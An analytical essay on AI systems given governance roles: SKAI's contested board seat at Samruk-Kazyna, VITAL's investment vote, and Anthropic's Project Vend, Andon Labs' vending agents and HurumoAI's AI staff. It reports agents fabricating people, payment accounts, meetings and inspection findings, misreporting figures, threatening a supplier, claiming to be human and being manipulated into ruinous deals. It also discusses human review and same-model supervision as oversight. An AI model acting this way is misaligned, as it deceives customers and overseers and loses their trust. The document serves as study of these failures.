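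From late September until 20 December 2025, the board had six human members and SKAI. It decides by simple majority, so if all seven voted, SKAI's vote would decide the outcome only if the humans split three to three.

Unanimous votes do not prove that SKAI approves proposals without scrutiny, because committees examine them before the board does and human directors often agree too. SKAI's written conclusions would be better evidence of its influence than its votes. If a conclusion led managers to change a proposal before the meeting, the vote count would not reflect that.

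### Whether SKAI's vote has legal force

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Yersain Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, examined this problem for investors in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). He is not the fund's manager of the same surname.

The fund's defence relied on a separate law that governs Samruk-Kazyna. Under Article 8(1) of that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Yersain Ospanov replied that the article establishes who chooses the directors but creates no special rule about who is eligible. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies* (2003) supports his reading because it applies to the fund unless the fund's own law provides otherwise.

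Kazakhstan's financial regulator reached the same conclusion. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the regulator about SKAI and published the reply in January 2026. The regulator wrote that the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal responsibility and a fiduciary duty to act loyally in the company's interest.

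SKAI's vote therefore probably has no legal force. But the regulator's answer is not a court judgment, and it did not remove SKAI from the board. The *Board of Directors* page of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for 2025 still lists SKAI as a member, alongside a director who joined in April 2026.

The same report lists four independent directors, all human, although the fund had told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was joining as an independent director. Under the company law, an independent director cannot be affiliated with the company or subordinate to its officials. Even if software were eligible, SKAI would have trouble meeting that test because it runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

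Absentee voting, in which directors return ballots instead of meeting, creates another difficulty. The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 this way. The other five were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six was an absentee vote. Yersain Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. Directors may not delegate their job, and Ospanov warns that the work of SKAI's human operators could count as delegation.

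Few people can challenge a decision. Article 58 gives that right to a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and to a shareholder if the decision infringes the shareholder's rights or the company's. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board, so QAMS's members cannot sue as shareholders. The association said it had instead asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

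Outside investors are most at risk if a court cancels a board decision over SKAI's participation, because the board decides on bond issues and on buying or selling large stakes in other companies. Yersain Ospanov advises anyone making a deal with the fund's group to obtain a written promise of compensation in case this happens. SKAI's vote is most open to challenge when it decides the result, as when a proposal passes four to three with its support and would be tied without it. A proposal that all six humans supported would still have a majority without SKAI.

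### VITAL's vote and the claim that it saved the fund

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in treatments for age-related diseases, made the earliest of these appointments. Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) reported that on 13 May 2014 the firm said it had formally acknowledged a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) as an equal member of its board. The British company Aging Analytics developed the program and licensed it to the firm, according to Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*.

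Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described VITAL as the sixth member of Deep Knowledge Ventures' board, with a vote on investments. Charles Groome of the firm told the outlet that the goal was to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision-maker, which suggests that publicity was part of the purpose and that VITAL was not yet independent. Klee's *This algorithm now sits on a venture capital firm's board of directors* cited a BBC report that VITAL had already approved two investments, but added that most technology writers and experts saw the promotion as something of a publicity stunt.

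The evidence is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Dan Hon, who writes a technology newsletter, found that the press release cited Business Insider, which cited the website Betabeat, which cited the press release. Hon also pointed out that making investment decisions is very different from being a director. A firm can let a program vote on investments if its partners agree, but Hong Kong law does not allow software to be a director.

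The 2014 reports were about VITAL's equal vote, but the firm later said that VITAL had kept it from making bad investments. *Artificial Intelligence In The Boardroom* (Musyoka, 2018) quotes a 2017 Nikkei Asian Review article in which Dmitry Kaminskiy, the managing partner, credited VITAL with the fund's survival. Without the program's analysis, he said, the firm would have backed "overhyped projects" and failed.

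His remark could mean that the partners were not allowed to invest in a company VITAL had rejected. It could equally mean that they found VITAL's warnings convincing, so it is not evidence that they had to obey them. AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence* reports that Finkel, Australia's chief scientist, later told a governance conference that VITAL was still on the board and that a successor was ready. Finkel was an outsider, and his account does not establish what VITAL could block.

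Kaminskiy's claim that VITAL saved the fund is hard to test without a dated list of the companies VITAL rejected. The list would need to show which ones the partners had wanted to invest in and what happened to those companies afterwards. Many young biotech companies fail, so even a program that rejected companies at random would have helped the fund avoid some losses.

### Why a veto can carry more authority than a vote

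Suppose a fund's five partners are considering a $2 million investment in a company with a new arthritis drug. Four favour it and one opposes it. The fund's AI system rates the trial data as weak and recommends against the investment.

An AI might oppose an investment that four of five partners support. If the AI has a sixth vote, the investment goes ahead by four votes to two. If the partners have instead agreed to invest only in companies that the AI approves, its opposition blocks the investment, even though nobody has called it a director.

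The difference between a vote and a veto grows over a year. Suppose a majority of the five partners favours 40 proposals, four of them by three votes to two, and the AI opposes one in four proposals, including one in four of the close ones. As a sixth voter, it can stop a proposal only when exactly three partners are in favour, because its opposition then produces a tie. It would therefore stop one investment in the year, compared with ten if it had a veto.

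An AI with a veto cannot use it to choose an investment or spend money, and the partners who agreed to the veto rule can change it. If they waive the rule whenever they like a company enough, the AI is only an adviser. The best measure of the AI's authority is how often the partners wanted to invest but complied with its refusal.

The partners may also lose the ability to judge the AI's rejections. If it screens companies before anyone else sees them, the partners learn nothing about those it rejects. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, their chance of being informed falls to almost zero. They could guard against this by studying a random tenth of the rejected companies.

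## The first phase of Project Vend, in which Claude ran a shop

Companies that announced AI executives and directors published few details of what the systems did. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published more about Project Vend, including part of the agent's instructions, a list of its tools and an account of its mistakes. The agent, Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to a results chart described by The Decoder. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the trial is not evidence about current models.

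Andon Labs had the idea for the shop. In February 2025 it released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon's founders recalled thinking that a version with real goods sounded fun and might be scientifically useful. They expected vandalism in a public place, so they asked for space from Anthropic, which was already a customer for their tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models.

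### A refrigerator, a system prompt and five tools

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Customers helped themselves and paid through Venmo, a mobile payment service. *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an account of the project in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that the shop had no locks and that Claudius could not detect theft.

Anthropic published part of the system prompt, in which the experimenters instructed Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. They told it not to order much more than would fit, which was about 10 items per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in storage. They also described Claudius as a digital agent that could hire people from Andon Labs at an hourly rate for physical work such as restocking, and ask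 them questions for free.

Claudius had five tools:

- web search, for finding products and suppliers;
- email, for requesting labour and writing to wholesalers;
- notes, for keeping information such as the shop's balance and projected cash flow;
- Slack, a workplace chat service, where staff could ask for products and report problems;
- a control for changing prices at the checkout.

The email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the agent knew that the firm supplied its labour but not that it was also dealing with the firm for goods. Willison instead writes that people intercepted and reviewed the emails before any contact with the outside world. In both accounts, people kept Claudius from emailing real suppliers directly.

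This arrangement made the business easier to run than an ordinary shop. A real wholesaler might demand a minimum order, deliver late or push an inexperienced buyer into a bad contract. Andon Labs wanted the experiment to continue, so it had little reason to do any of these things.

### What Claudius could decide

| Matter | Claudius | People |
|---|---|---|
| What to stock | Chose the products | Asked for products on Slack |
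| Prices | Set and changed them | Bargained, but did not approve them |
| Restocking and dropping products | Decided when | Carried goods to the shop and filled it |
| Replies to customers | Wrote them | Sometimes corrected them afterwards |
| Buying goods | Chose what to order | Obtained the goods; Claudius could not pay suppliers |
| Instructions, tools and the model itself | No say | Anthropic and Andon Labs decided |

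The experimenters let Claudius set prices. They also gave it wide discretion over what to stock, telling it that it could go beyond the usual office snacks and drinks.

For purchases, however, Anthropic still gave Claudius no payment interface, so that the agent would always check with a human before buying, as the company explained in its December 2025 report on the project. This check still seems to have left commercial judgement to Claudius. According to TIME, it ordered around 40 tungsten cubes, prized only for being surprisingly heavy, and the cubes arrived. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people kept the formal authority to refuse an order, while Claudius had much of the real authority over what the shop sold.

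Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew into a striking demonstration of "autonomous AI in the real world". In the first phase, "autonomous" describes the pricing better than the purchasing or the physical work.

### Trading results

Claudius reduced the shop's net worth from $1,000 to just under $800 in five weeks, according to TIME, which received the results from Anthropic before publication.

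Anthropic attributed the steepest drop to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below what it had paid. If the accounts value stock at cost, buying it does not lower the value of the business, because $100 in cash becomes a $100 cube. If they use a selling price of $80, the value falls by $20 on the day of the purchase. Anthropic did not publish its method, but a drop at the time of purchase suggests that it used selling prices or left out unsold stock. The brief recovery after the purchase, which The Decoder describes, would fit leaving out unsold stock, since each sale would then add money to the accounts.

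The $200 loss was small in absolute terms. It comes to $5 for each of the 40 cubes, although profits on other goods may have hidden a larger loss on the metal.

One employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius started to offer what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without researching what the cubes would cost. It also could not easily see its own costs, because Anthropic did not make the purchase price of every item in stock permanently visible to it until the second phase.

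Claudius also missed chances to make a profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future stocking decisions. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery and labour, more than two-fifths of what the shop lost over the whole trial.

Claude raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept selling it there after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it resumed offering discount codes within days of announcing a plan to drop them.

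Claudius did some of the work well. When staff asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It kept track of stock and reordered when goods ran low. After an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do this. It also refused requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances. TIME reports that staff tried to buy methamphetamine, among other things.

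Most of the successes were tasks that Claudius could finish in one go, such as a search or a refusal. Most of the costly mistakes came when it had to weigh a request against the cost of meeting it, or stick to a decision for more than a few days. A shopkeeper constantly has to do both, which an assistant that answers questions rarely does.

### The identity episode of 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius's replies turned hostile and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The exchange went on overnight. Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then began to write as if it were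 human.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a message quoted by TIME, Claudius claimed to be at the vending machine already and promised to stay until 10:30. Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

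Claudius eventually mentioned that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security, which never took place, where someone explained that an April Fool's joke had made it believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be human and returned to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. It acknowledged that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, for example that the messages it had been told were emails actually went through Slack. The setup also hid Andon Labs' role as wholesaler, but Anthropic does not report that Claudius found out about it.

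In an earlier breakdown, the agent's text also conflicted with its surroundings. In Latent Space's interview, Andon Labs' founders described a Vending-Bench run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its simulated business. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the $2 daily fee for the machine's location. The model reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime and, when nobody answered, sent increasingly frantic notices. In both cases, the agent kept receiving information that contradicted what it had already written. This may have contributed to the breakdowns, but two cases are too few to establish that. Running the same shop with an honest description of its messaging system and its supplier would be a better test.

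The system prompt had described Claudius as a digital agent, so the model had the correct information throughout. The consequences of the episode were mild because Claudius could not send real emails and its customers knew it was software. A supplier who received a threat to end a contract might have taken it seriously. Andon Labs provided both the labour and the goods, so a real break with the firm would have closed the shop.

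Anthropic also raised the concern that if one model breaks down under certain conditions, agents that businesses run on related models might break down at the same time. A company that replaced ten managers with ten copies of one agent would lose some of the protection it gets from employing people who make different mistakes.

### Whether better scaffolding would have helped

Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on the scaffolding and proposed improving it with structured reflection on how the business was doing, better search tools, and software for recording dealings with each customer. In the longer term, developers could train a model for business by reinforcement learning, rewarding sound decisions but not sales of metal at a loss. Anthropic also speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

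Weak scaffolding explains some of the mistakes better than others. Missing cost records could explain why Claude sold items below cost, and a simple program could block such sales. If a tool created payment links, Claude would not need to write out account details and would have no opportunity to invent them.

Missing tools are harder to blame for the Irn-Bru and Coke Zero mistakes. A customer had offered Claudius $100 for the Irn-Bru, and it could have found the $15 price with its search tool. Another customer had told it about the free Coke Zero. A better customer database would have stored both messages, but Claudius already had them and drew no useful conclusion. Missing tools explain the identity episode least well, since Anthropic could not identify its cause.

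In its December 2025 report, Anthropic still gave a lack of scaffolding as the likely reason. By then it had moved Claudius to newer models, rewritten its instructions and added tools in overlapping steps, so the second phase cannot show how much each change contributed. A full comparison would need to test both the old model with better tools and the new model with the old tools.

### Andon Labs' other vending machines

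Andon Labs put similar machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025), released on 28 August, covers seven machines at AI companies and related firms. Six language models had run them, more than 500 people had used them, and total sales had passed $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff intervened regularly.

The agents made mistakes much like Claudius's, sometimes on a larger scale. One running Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. Another customer asked for a thousand of them, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the credit itself, so the shop apparently received nothing.

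When somebody asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue, but still listed the customer's $1,000 as a major cash injection. It then cancelled the Happy Hour orders. Andon Labs counts $49,000 as a direct loss on the credit, but the shop would have actually lost money only if it had supplied goods in exchange for that credit.

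Andon Labs also found agents inventing people and things, as Claudius had with Sarah. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped just before payment. When an Andon Labs staff member challenged the claim, the agent gave a name for the program and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, said that a pricing and finance team set the shop's prices and, when asked who was on the team, gave four names. The same model made up safety inspection findings and a link to the report.

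Andon Labs thinks most of its agents' false statements are unintentional. Correct information may have dropped out of the context window, or the agent may have failed to check a claim with a tool. The gpt-oss-20b cases look different because Andon Labs published the text the model generated before it answered. In the pricing case, the model wrote there that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones, and then listed the four names it went on to use. Memory loss does not explain this very well. Claudius's invented contract and security meeting are harder to classify because Anthropic published no comparable text for them.

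Human control over purchases and outgoing messages prevented some of the damage. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing them. The email failed human review and was not sent. People also made Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person had to complete every purchase.

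Andon Labs' staff read almost all customer conversations to find such cases. Other language models checked the agents' remaining output in short, overlapping stretches, which saved money but meant they often could not determine whether a statement was true. The firm periodically gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the record. It also read a notebook it had given the agents, which it had told them nobody else could read.

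Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown, or try to collect customers' sensitive information. An agent acting as chief executive over two others used the most alarming language. It wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis after staff had left refund requests unanswered for about half an hour. It also produced many useless notes and tasks in the same style, but took no equally drastic action.

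The report is good evidence that these mistakes were not unique to Claude Sonnet 3.7, since models from two developers made them. It is weaker evidence of how common they were. *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report*, a post announcing the report, describes the aim as sharing "alarming incidents", so the examples are a selection, and they come without rates. The machines were also not independent, since Andon Labs built the scaffolding for all of them and most of the customers probably knew a good deal about AI. Several of the quoted agents call their business "Vendings and Stuff", which is also the name of Claudius's business at Anthropic, so some of the examples may come from the same office.

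In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs had already improved Claudius's scaffolding and made it more reliable. Two months later, according to the report, none of the agents was earning a meaningful profit, even with newer models available. The first round of improvements was not enough to change that, though better tools may still have reduced the losses.

### The forecast of AI middle managers

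Despite the loss, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It expected quickly improving models and better scaffolding to reduce the failures. In some cases, an AI manager would only have to match human performance at a lower cost for companies to adopt it. Anthropic left open whether such managers would replace existing jobs or make new kinds of business possible.

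The argument about cost is reasonable, but the trial did not produce the numbers to test it. As an invented example, if a human manager worked four hours a week at $25 an hour and the shop broke even before wages, the owner would lose $500 over five weeks, compared with the $200 that Claudius lost. Claudius would be cheaper by $300, which would pay for 12 hours of staff time at the same rate, or about two and a half hours a week. If staff spent longer than that correcting Claudius, the human would be cheaper, even before counting the token cost.

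Anthropic published no figures for token costs, staff time spent on supervision or the fees Claudius paid Andon Labs. It also had no human-run shop for comparison. A person might have lost money too in an office where drinks were free and tungsten was a fad. Anthropic could have tested this by giving someone the same $1,000, refrigerator and customers for another five weeks. Limiting that person to Claudius's tools would have shown how much of the difficulty came from managing a shop through search, notes and chat.

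### How far one shop's results extend

Claudius ran the shop only once, and luck could have changed the result. Repeated runs differ even in simulation. In the current results of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 5 ended a simulated year with an average of $11,182 over five runs, plus or minus $2,094. A physical shop has more sources of chance, since one employee's joke can create demand for 40 metal cubes. The total of just under $800 is therefore a rough measure of Claudius's ability. The individual mistakes are more informative, because pricing an item below cost is a mistake whatever the month's final result.

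The customers were also unusual. They worked for Anthropic, which had made the model and says they immediately tried to get it to misbehave. Fewer customers would do this in an ordinary shop. But they also gave Claudius free business advice, such as the suggestion about advance orders, and could warn it of its mistakes on Slack.

A later trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom suggests that customers strongly affect how such an agent behaves. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the newspaper's account, the first agent there also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of employees could write to it, but its defences weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Because the journalists were outsiders reporting first-hand, their account is a useful check on Anthropic's, although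 Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the system.

Almost all other information about the first phase comes from Anthropic. The Decoder and Willison worked from its report, and TIME received the research from the company and interviewed its staff. Andon Labs had inside knowledge of the experiment, but Anthropic was its customer. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing embarrassing failures, so its account of those is fairly credible. Its claims that the failures were fixable and that AI managers were coming deserve more caution, because Anthropic sells AI models and benefits if businesses believe these claims.

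Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that early models often broke down before the end of the simulated year, whereas current ones complete it every time. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance in Andon Labs' table, at $15,515. A high balance in a simulation does not show that the model would make a profit in an office, and Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 report that simulations "only get you so far".

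## The second phase of Project Vend and AI chief executives over other AI agents

After the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop going but replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius new instructions and tools and added two more AI agents, one of which, Seymour Cash, became chief executive. By December 2025, when Anthropic reported the results, the business had two machines in San Francisco and one site each in New York and London. Anthropic had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against customers who tried to trick it.

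The shop did better in the second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. Anthropic wrote, a little more cautiously, that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. When customers dealt in good faith, Claudius now found goods reliably, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. But Anthropic joked that a cynic might question expanding a business that could not yet reliably profit from its most popular items.

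### New tools and a required price check

Several of the new tools match mistakes from the first phase.

| New tool | What Claudius could do with it | Related trouble in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Compare a price with what the item had cost | Sold metal cubes below cost |
| Web browser and deeper search | Check prices and delivery details, and compare suppliers | Quoted prices without research |
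| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | Sent customers to an account that did not exist |
| Customer relationship software | Track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Had only its own notes |
| Reminders | Return to a task later | Dropped decisions within days |

Anthropic counts a procedure for handling requests for new products among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer these requests at once, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the offers were more realistic.

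Suppose a customer asks for a case of imported soda, and Claudius's first guess is $20 with delivery on Thursday. The supplier's website lists the case at $24 plus $9 for shipping, with delivery in ten days. If Claudius quotes its guess without checking the website, the shop loses $13 on the sale. After checking, it might instead ask for $45 and promise the case in two weeks. The customer may decline, but that would cost the shop almost nothing.

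Anthropic compared Claudius's required checks to bureaucracy, since checklists give a workplace an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. The comparison suits a language-model agent well. Claudius received its instructions with every new step, so it could carry out a check even if it had lost track of the bad sale that prompted it.

### Seymour Cash's record as chief executive

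Anthropic installed Cash to put more pressure on Claudius and to curb its discounts and free items. Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. Cash also told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval and that every price had to give a margin of at least 50 per cent. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Claudius managed decisions and Cash controlled them, although humans still had authority over both agents.

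Cash monitored sales, and in one message that Anthropic published, it praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208 per cent of target. Cash then gave third-quarter revenue as $2,649.20 out of a planned $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go. The remaining amount was actually $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more than Cash stated.

The error is only about half a per cent and probably had no effect on the shop. Cash may have produced a plausible figure without doing the subtraction, as language models can, or combined readings from two different times. A gap of $12,287.25 would be correct for revenue of $2,712.75. A spreadsheet would have kept the two figures consistent, and tracking revenue against a target was part of Cash's job.

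After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it refused about 11 per cent of them.

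Whether these changes saved money depends on how much each kind of generosity cost before Cash arrived. Let *D* be the monthly cost of discounts, *G* of free items, *R* of refunds and *C* of store credits. If each cost changed in proportion to the number of cases, the monthly saving was:

0.8*D* + 0.5*G* − 2*R* − *C*

Suppose that before Cash's arrival, discounts had cost $300 a month and free items $100. If refunds and credits had cost $50 each, the shop would have saved $140 a month after the change. If they had cost $100 each, it would have lost an extra $10 a month. Anthropic did not publish the starting amounts or make clear whether the figures allow for growth in sales. A shop with three times as many orders could have three times as many refunds without becoming more generous.

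An 11 per cent refusal rate would be reasonable if Claudius asked only for refunds that customers deserved. To check this, someone would have to judge a sample of the approved requests without knowing what Cash had decided. Anthropic doubted Cash's value and wrote that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. The drop in discounts could have come mostly from requiring Claudius to ask, regardless of how Cash answered.

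### Supervision by a second copy of the same model

Cash had its own instructions and tools but ran on the same model as Claudius. Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and again suspected that training the model to be helpful was the cause. A customer complaint that persuaded Claudius to ask for a refund was likely to persuade Cash to approve it. When an employee proposed an illegal contract for onions, neither agent objected.

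A small calculation shows how much this can weaken a supervisor. Suppose that Claudius and Cash each misjudge a fraction *p* of cases, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The share of cases that both get wrong is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each agent is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases, so the supervisor stops four mistakes out of five. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.75, both are wrong in 16 per cent of cases and the supervisor stops one in five, and with a correlation of 1 it stops none.

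These numbers are invented. Anthropic did not measure the correlation, but could do so by giving each agent the same requests separately and having people mark the answers. A supervisor running on another developer's model might make different mistakes, though it could also tend to agree with customers if its developer had trained it to be helpful too.

A supervisor also needs information that its subordinate lacks. If Claudius falsely reported that a customer had received a damaged item, Cash could catch the error only by checking the claim against another source, such as a photograph or the delivery record. This is probably why the required price check worked better than the chief executive. The check brought in a supplier's actual price, which did not depend on how agreeable the model was, while Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model.

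### Clothius and the merchandise

The other new agent, Clothius, made custom T-shirts, hats, socks and other merchandise. It had tools for placing images on products and ordering them. Its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, and The Decoder reports that stress balls and personalised T-shirts had profit margins above 40 per cent. Hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50 per cent loss, and Anthropic wrote that it was not entirely sure why they had been so cheap.

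The hats were also priced below Cash's minimum margin of 50 per cent. Either the rule was not in force when Clothius priced them, Clothius ignored it, or Cash allowed the lower price.

Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. An agent that only makes merchandise needs fewer tools and has less unrelated material in its context window. Cash's job, by contrast, was to reconsider judgements Claudius had already made.

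The products may explain Clothius's results as much as the separate roles do. Claudius's drinks competed with free ones, but employees who wanted an Anthropic stress ball had few other places to get one. Clothius also made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them itself. Anthropic could have tested this by having Claudius sell the same merchandise with Clothius's tools.

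### What the reported profit leaves out

Anthropic did not define the profit shown in its charts. It published a margin for each of the 15 best-selling products, which suggests it subtracted their purchase cost from their selling price. It did not mention subtracting labour, engineering or token costs.

People did much of the work. Andon Labs built the hardware and software and stocked the refrigerators, and two Anthropic employees did the stocking in their own offices. Others gave the agents sales advice or rescued them from awkward deals with customers. Engineers kept revising the system throughout the second phase, work that an ordinary shop would have to pay for. Anthropic did not explain whether the profit on the cubes was net of the cost of the laser etching machine.

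If the $408.75 in Cash's message was 208 per cent of a day's target, the target was about $197. With a 40 per cent margin on everything, meeting that target would leave about $79 after paying for the goods. That would cover about three hours of human work at $25 an hour, before any token costs.

A profit that leaves out those costs can still show that Claudius had become better at pricing, but it is weak evidence that an AI can run a shop profitably on its own. The chart also combines all the locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a loss in London.

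The causes of the improvement are just as hard to separate. The steady profits began at about the time Anthropic released a better model, Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September 2025. Anthropic also wrote that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agents had stayed the same.

The company could have tested Cash's effect by switching the agent on and off every two weeks and changing nothing else. Comparing the periods with and without Cash over several months would have shown how many refunds and discounts it added or prevented. This would have been a slow way to test one change out of many, and Anthropic described the project as a free-form experiment.

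### HurumoAI's staff of AI agents

A journalist tried a similar arrangement in a start-up. Evan Ratliff, who had previously co-founded a media company, created HurumoAI in June 2025 and gave it an AI chief executive, Kyle Law. Ratliff was the only human in the company at first, and he called himself its silent co-founder. Matty Bohacek, a Stanford student, was his technical adviser. Ratliff wanted to test the prediction that one person with AI agents could build a billion-dollar company, as he explained in Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*

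HurumoAI had five AI employees. Megan Flores, the other AI co-founder, headed sales and marketing, and other agents handled technology, human resources and junior sales. The Online Journalism Awards' page on Ratliff's podcast, *Shell Game*, lists Lindy, Retell AI and ElevenLabs among the tools he used to build them.

Ratliff explained the set-up in *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), an episode of the podcast Shell Game. An incoming email or Slack message triggered an agent, which first decided whether it needed to do anything. If so, it looked in its memory, a Google document. It might then search the web or check its calendar before replying. Afterward, it added a summary of the exchange to its memory.

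The agents held a dozen meetings to design a logo of a chameleon inside a human brain, and later named the company's product Sloth Surf. When users are tempted to watch videos, they can tell Sloth Surf, and an AI agent watches the videos for them and emails a summary. Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that Sloth Surf had a decent number of users. Kyle had pitched the company to investors, but it had not raised any money.

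Ratliff kept the most important powers. He created the agents, paid for them and could edit their memories. He also chose the topic and participants for formal meetings. He admitted in the podcast that calling the company "AI run" was probably a stretch at that stage.

His account is useful because he saw the agents' work every day and, according to the podcast's closing notes, had no financial ties to the makers of the tools. But he was making a comic podcast, and he told Pioneers of AI that he half hoped Kyle would mess up an interview for the sake of the story. The incidents he describes probably happened, but he selected the funniest ones.

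Ratliff's agents are separate evidence that copies of a model tend to think alike. Megan and Tyler, the junior salesman, used the same language model at the same temperature, which controls how random the output is. When Kyle joked on Slack about "outdoor debugging", they replied in nearly identical words. Ratliff concluded that two such agents were "almost the same person" before their memories filled up.

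Raising the temperature setting made the agents' output more random but did not improve their judgement. Ratliff once raised it from 0.85 to 1.5 to get more original ideas for the logo, and the agents produced nonsense until he lowered it to about 1.1. A supervisor with a higher temperature would disagree with its subordinate more often, but many of the disagreements would be random.

Kyle's personality came largely from a few words Ratliff had written in its memory document, which said that it got up at six in the morning and checked the markets. Kyle began to describe itself in conversations as a "rise and grind" sort of person. Summaries of those conversations went into its memory, where it then found more and more evidence that the description was true. It came to sound like an aggressive chief executive, much as Cash did when it told Claudius to "build the empire", but the style did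 not make either agent a better manager.

### Conversations that went on for hours

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been writing to each other all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly grown from $0 to $527. It also claimed an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shop's locations were all in North America and Europe. Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement and listed its own triumphs, including 27 notes that recorded the journey.

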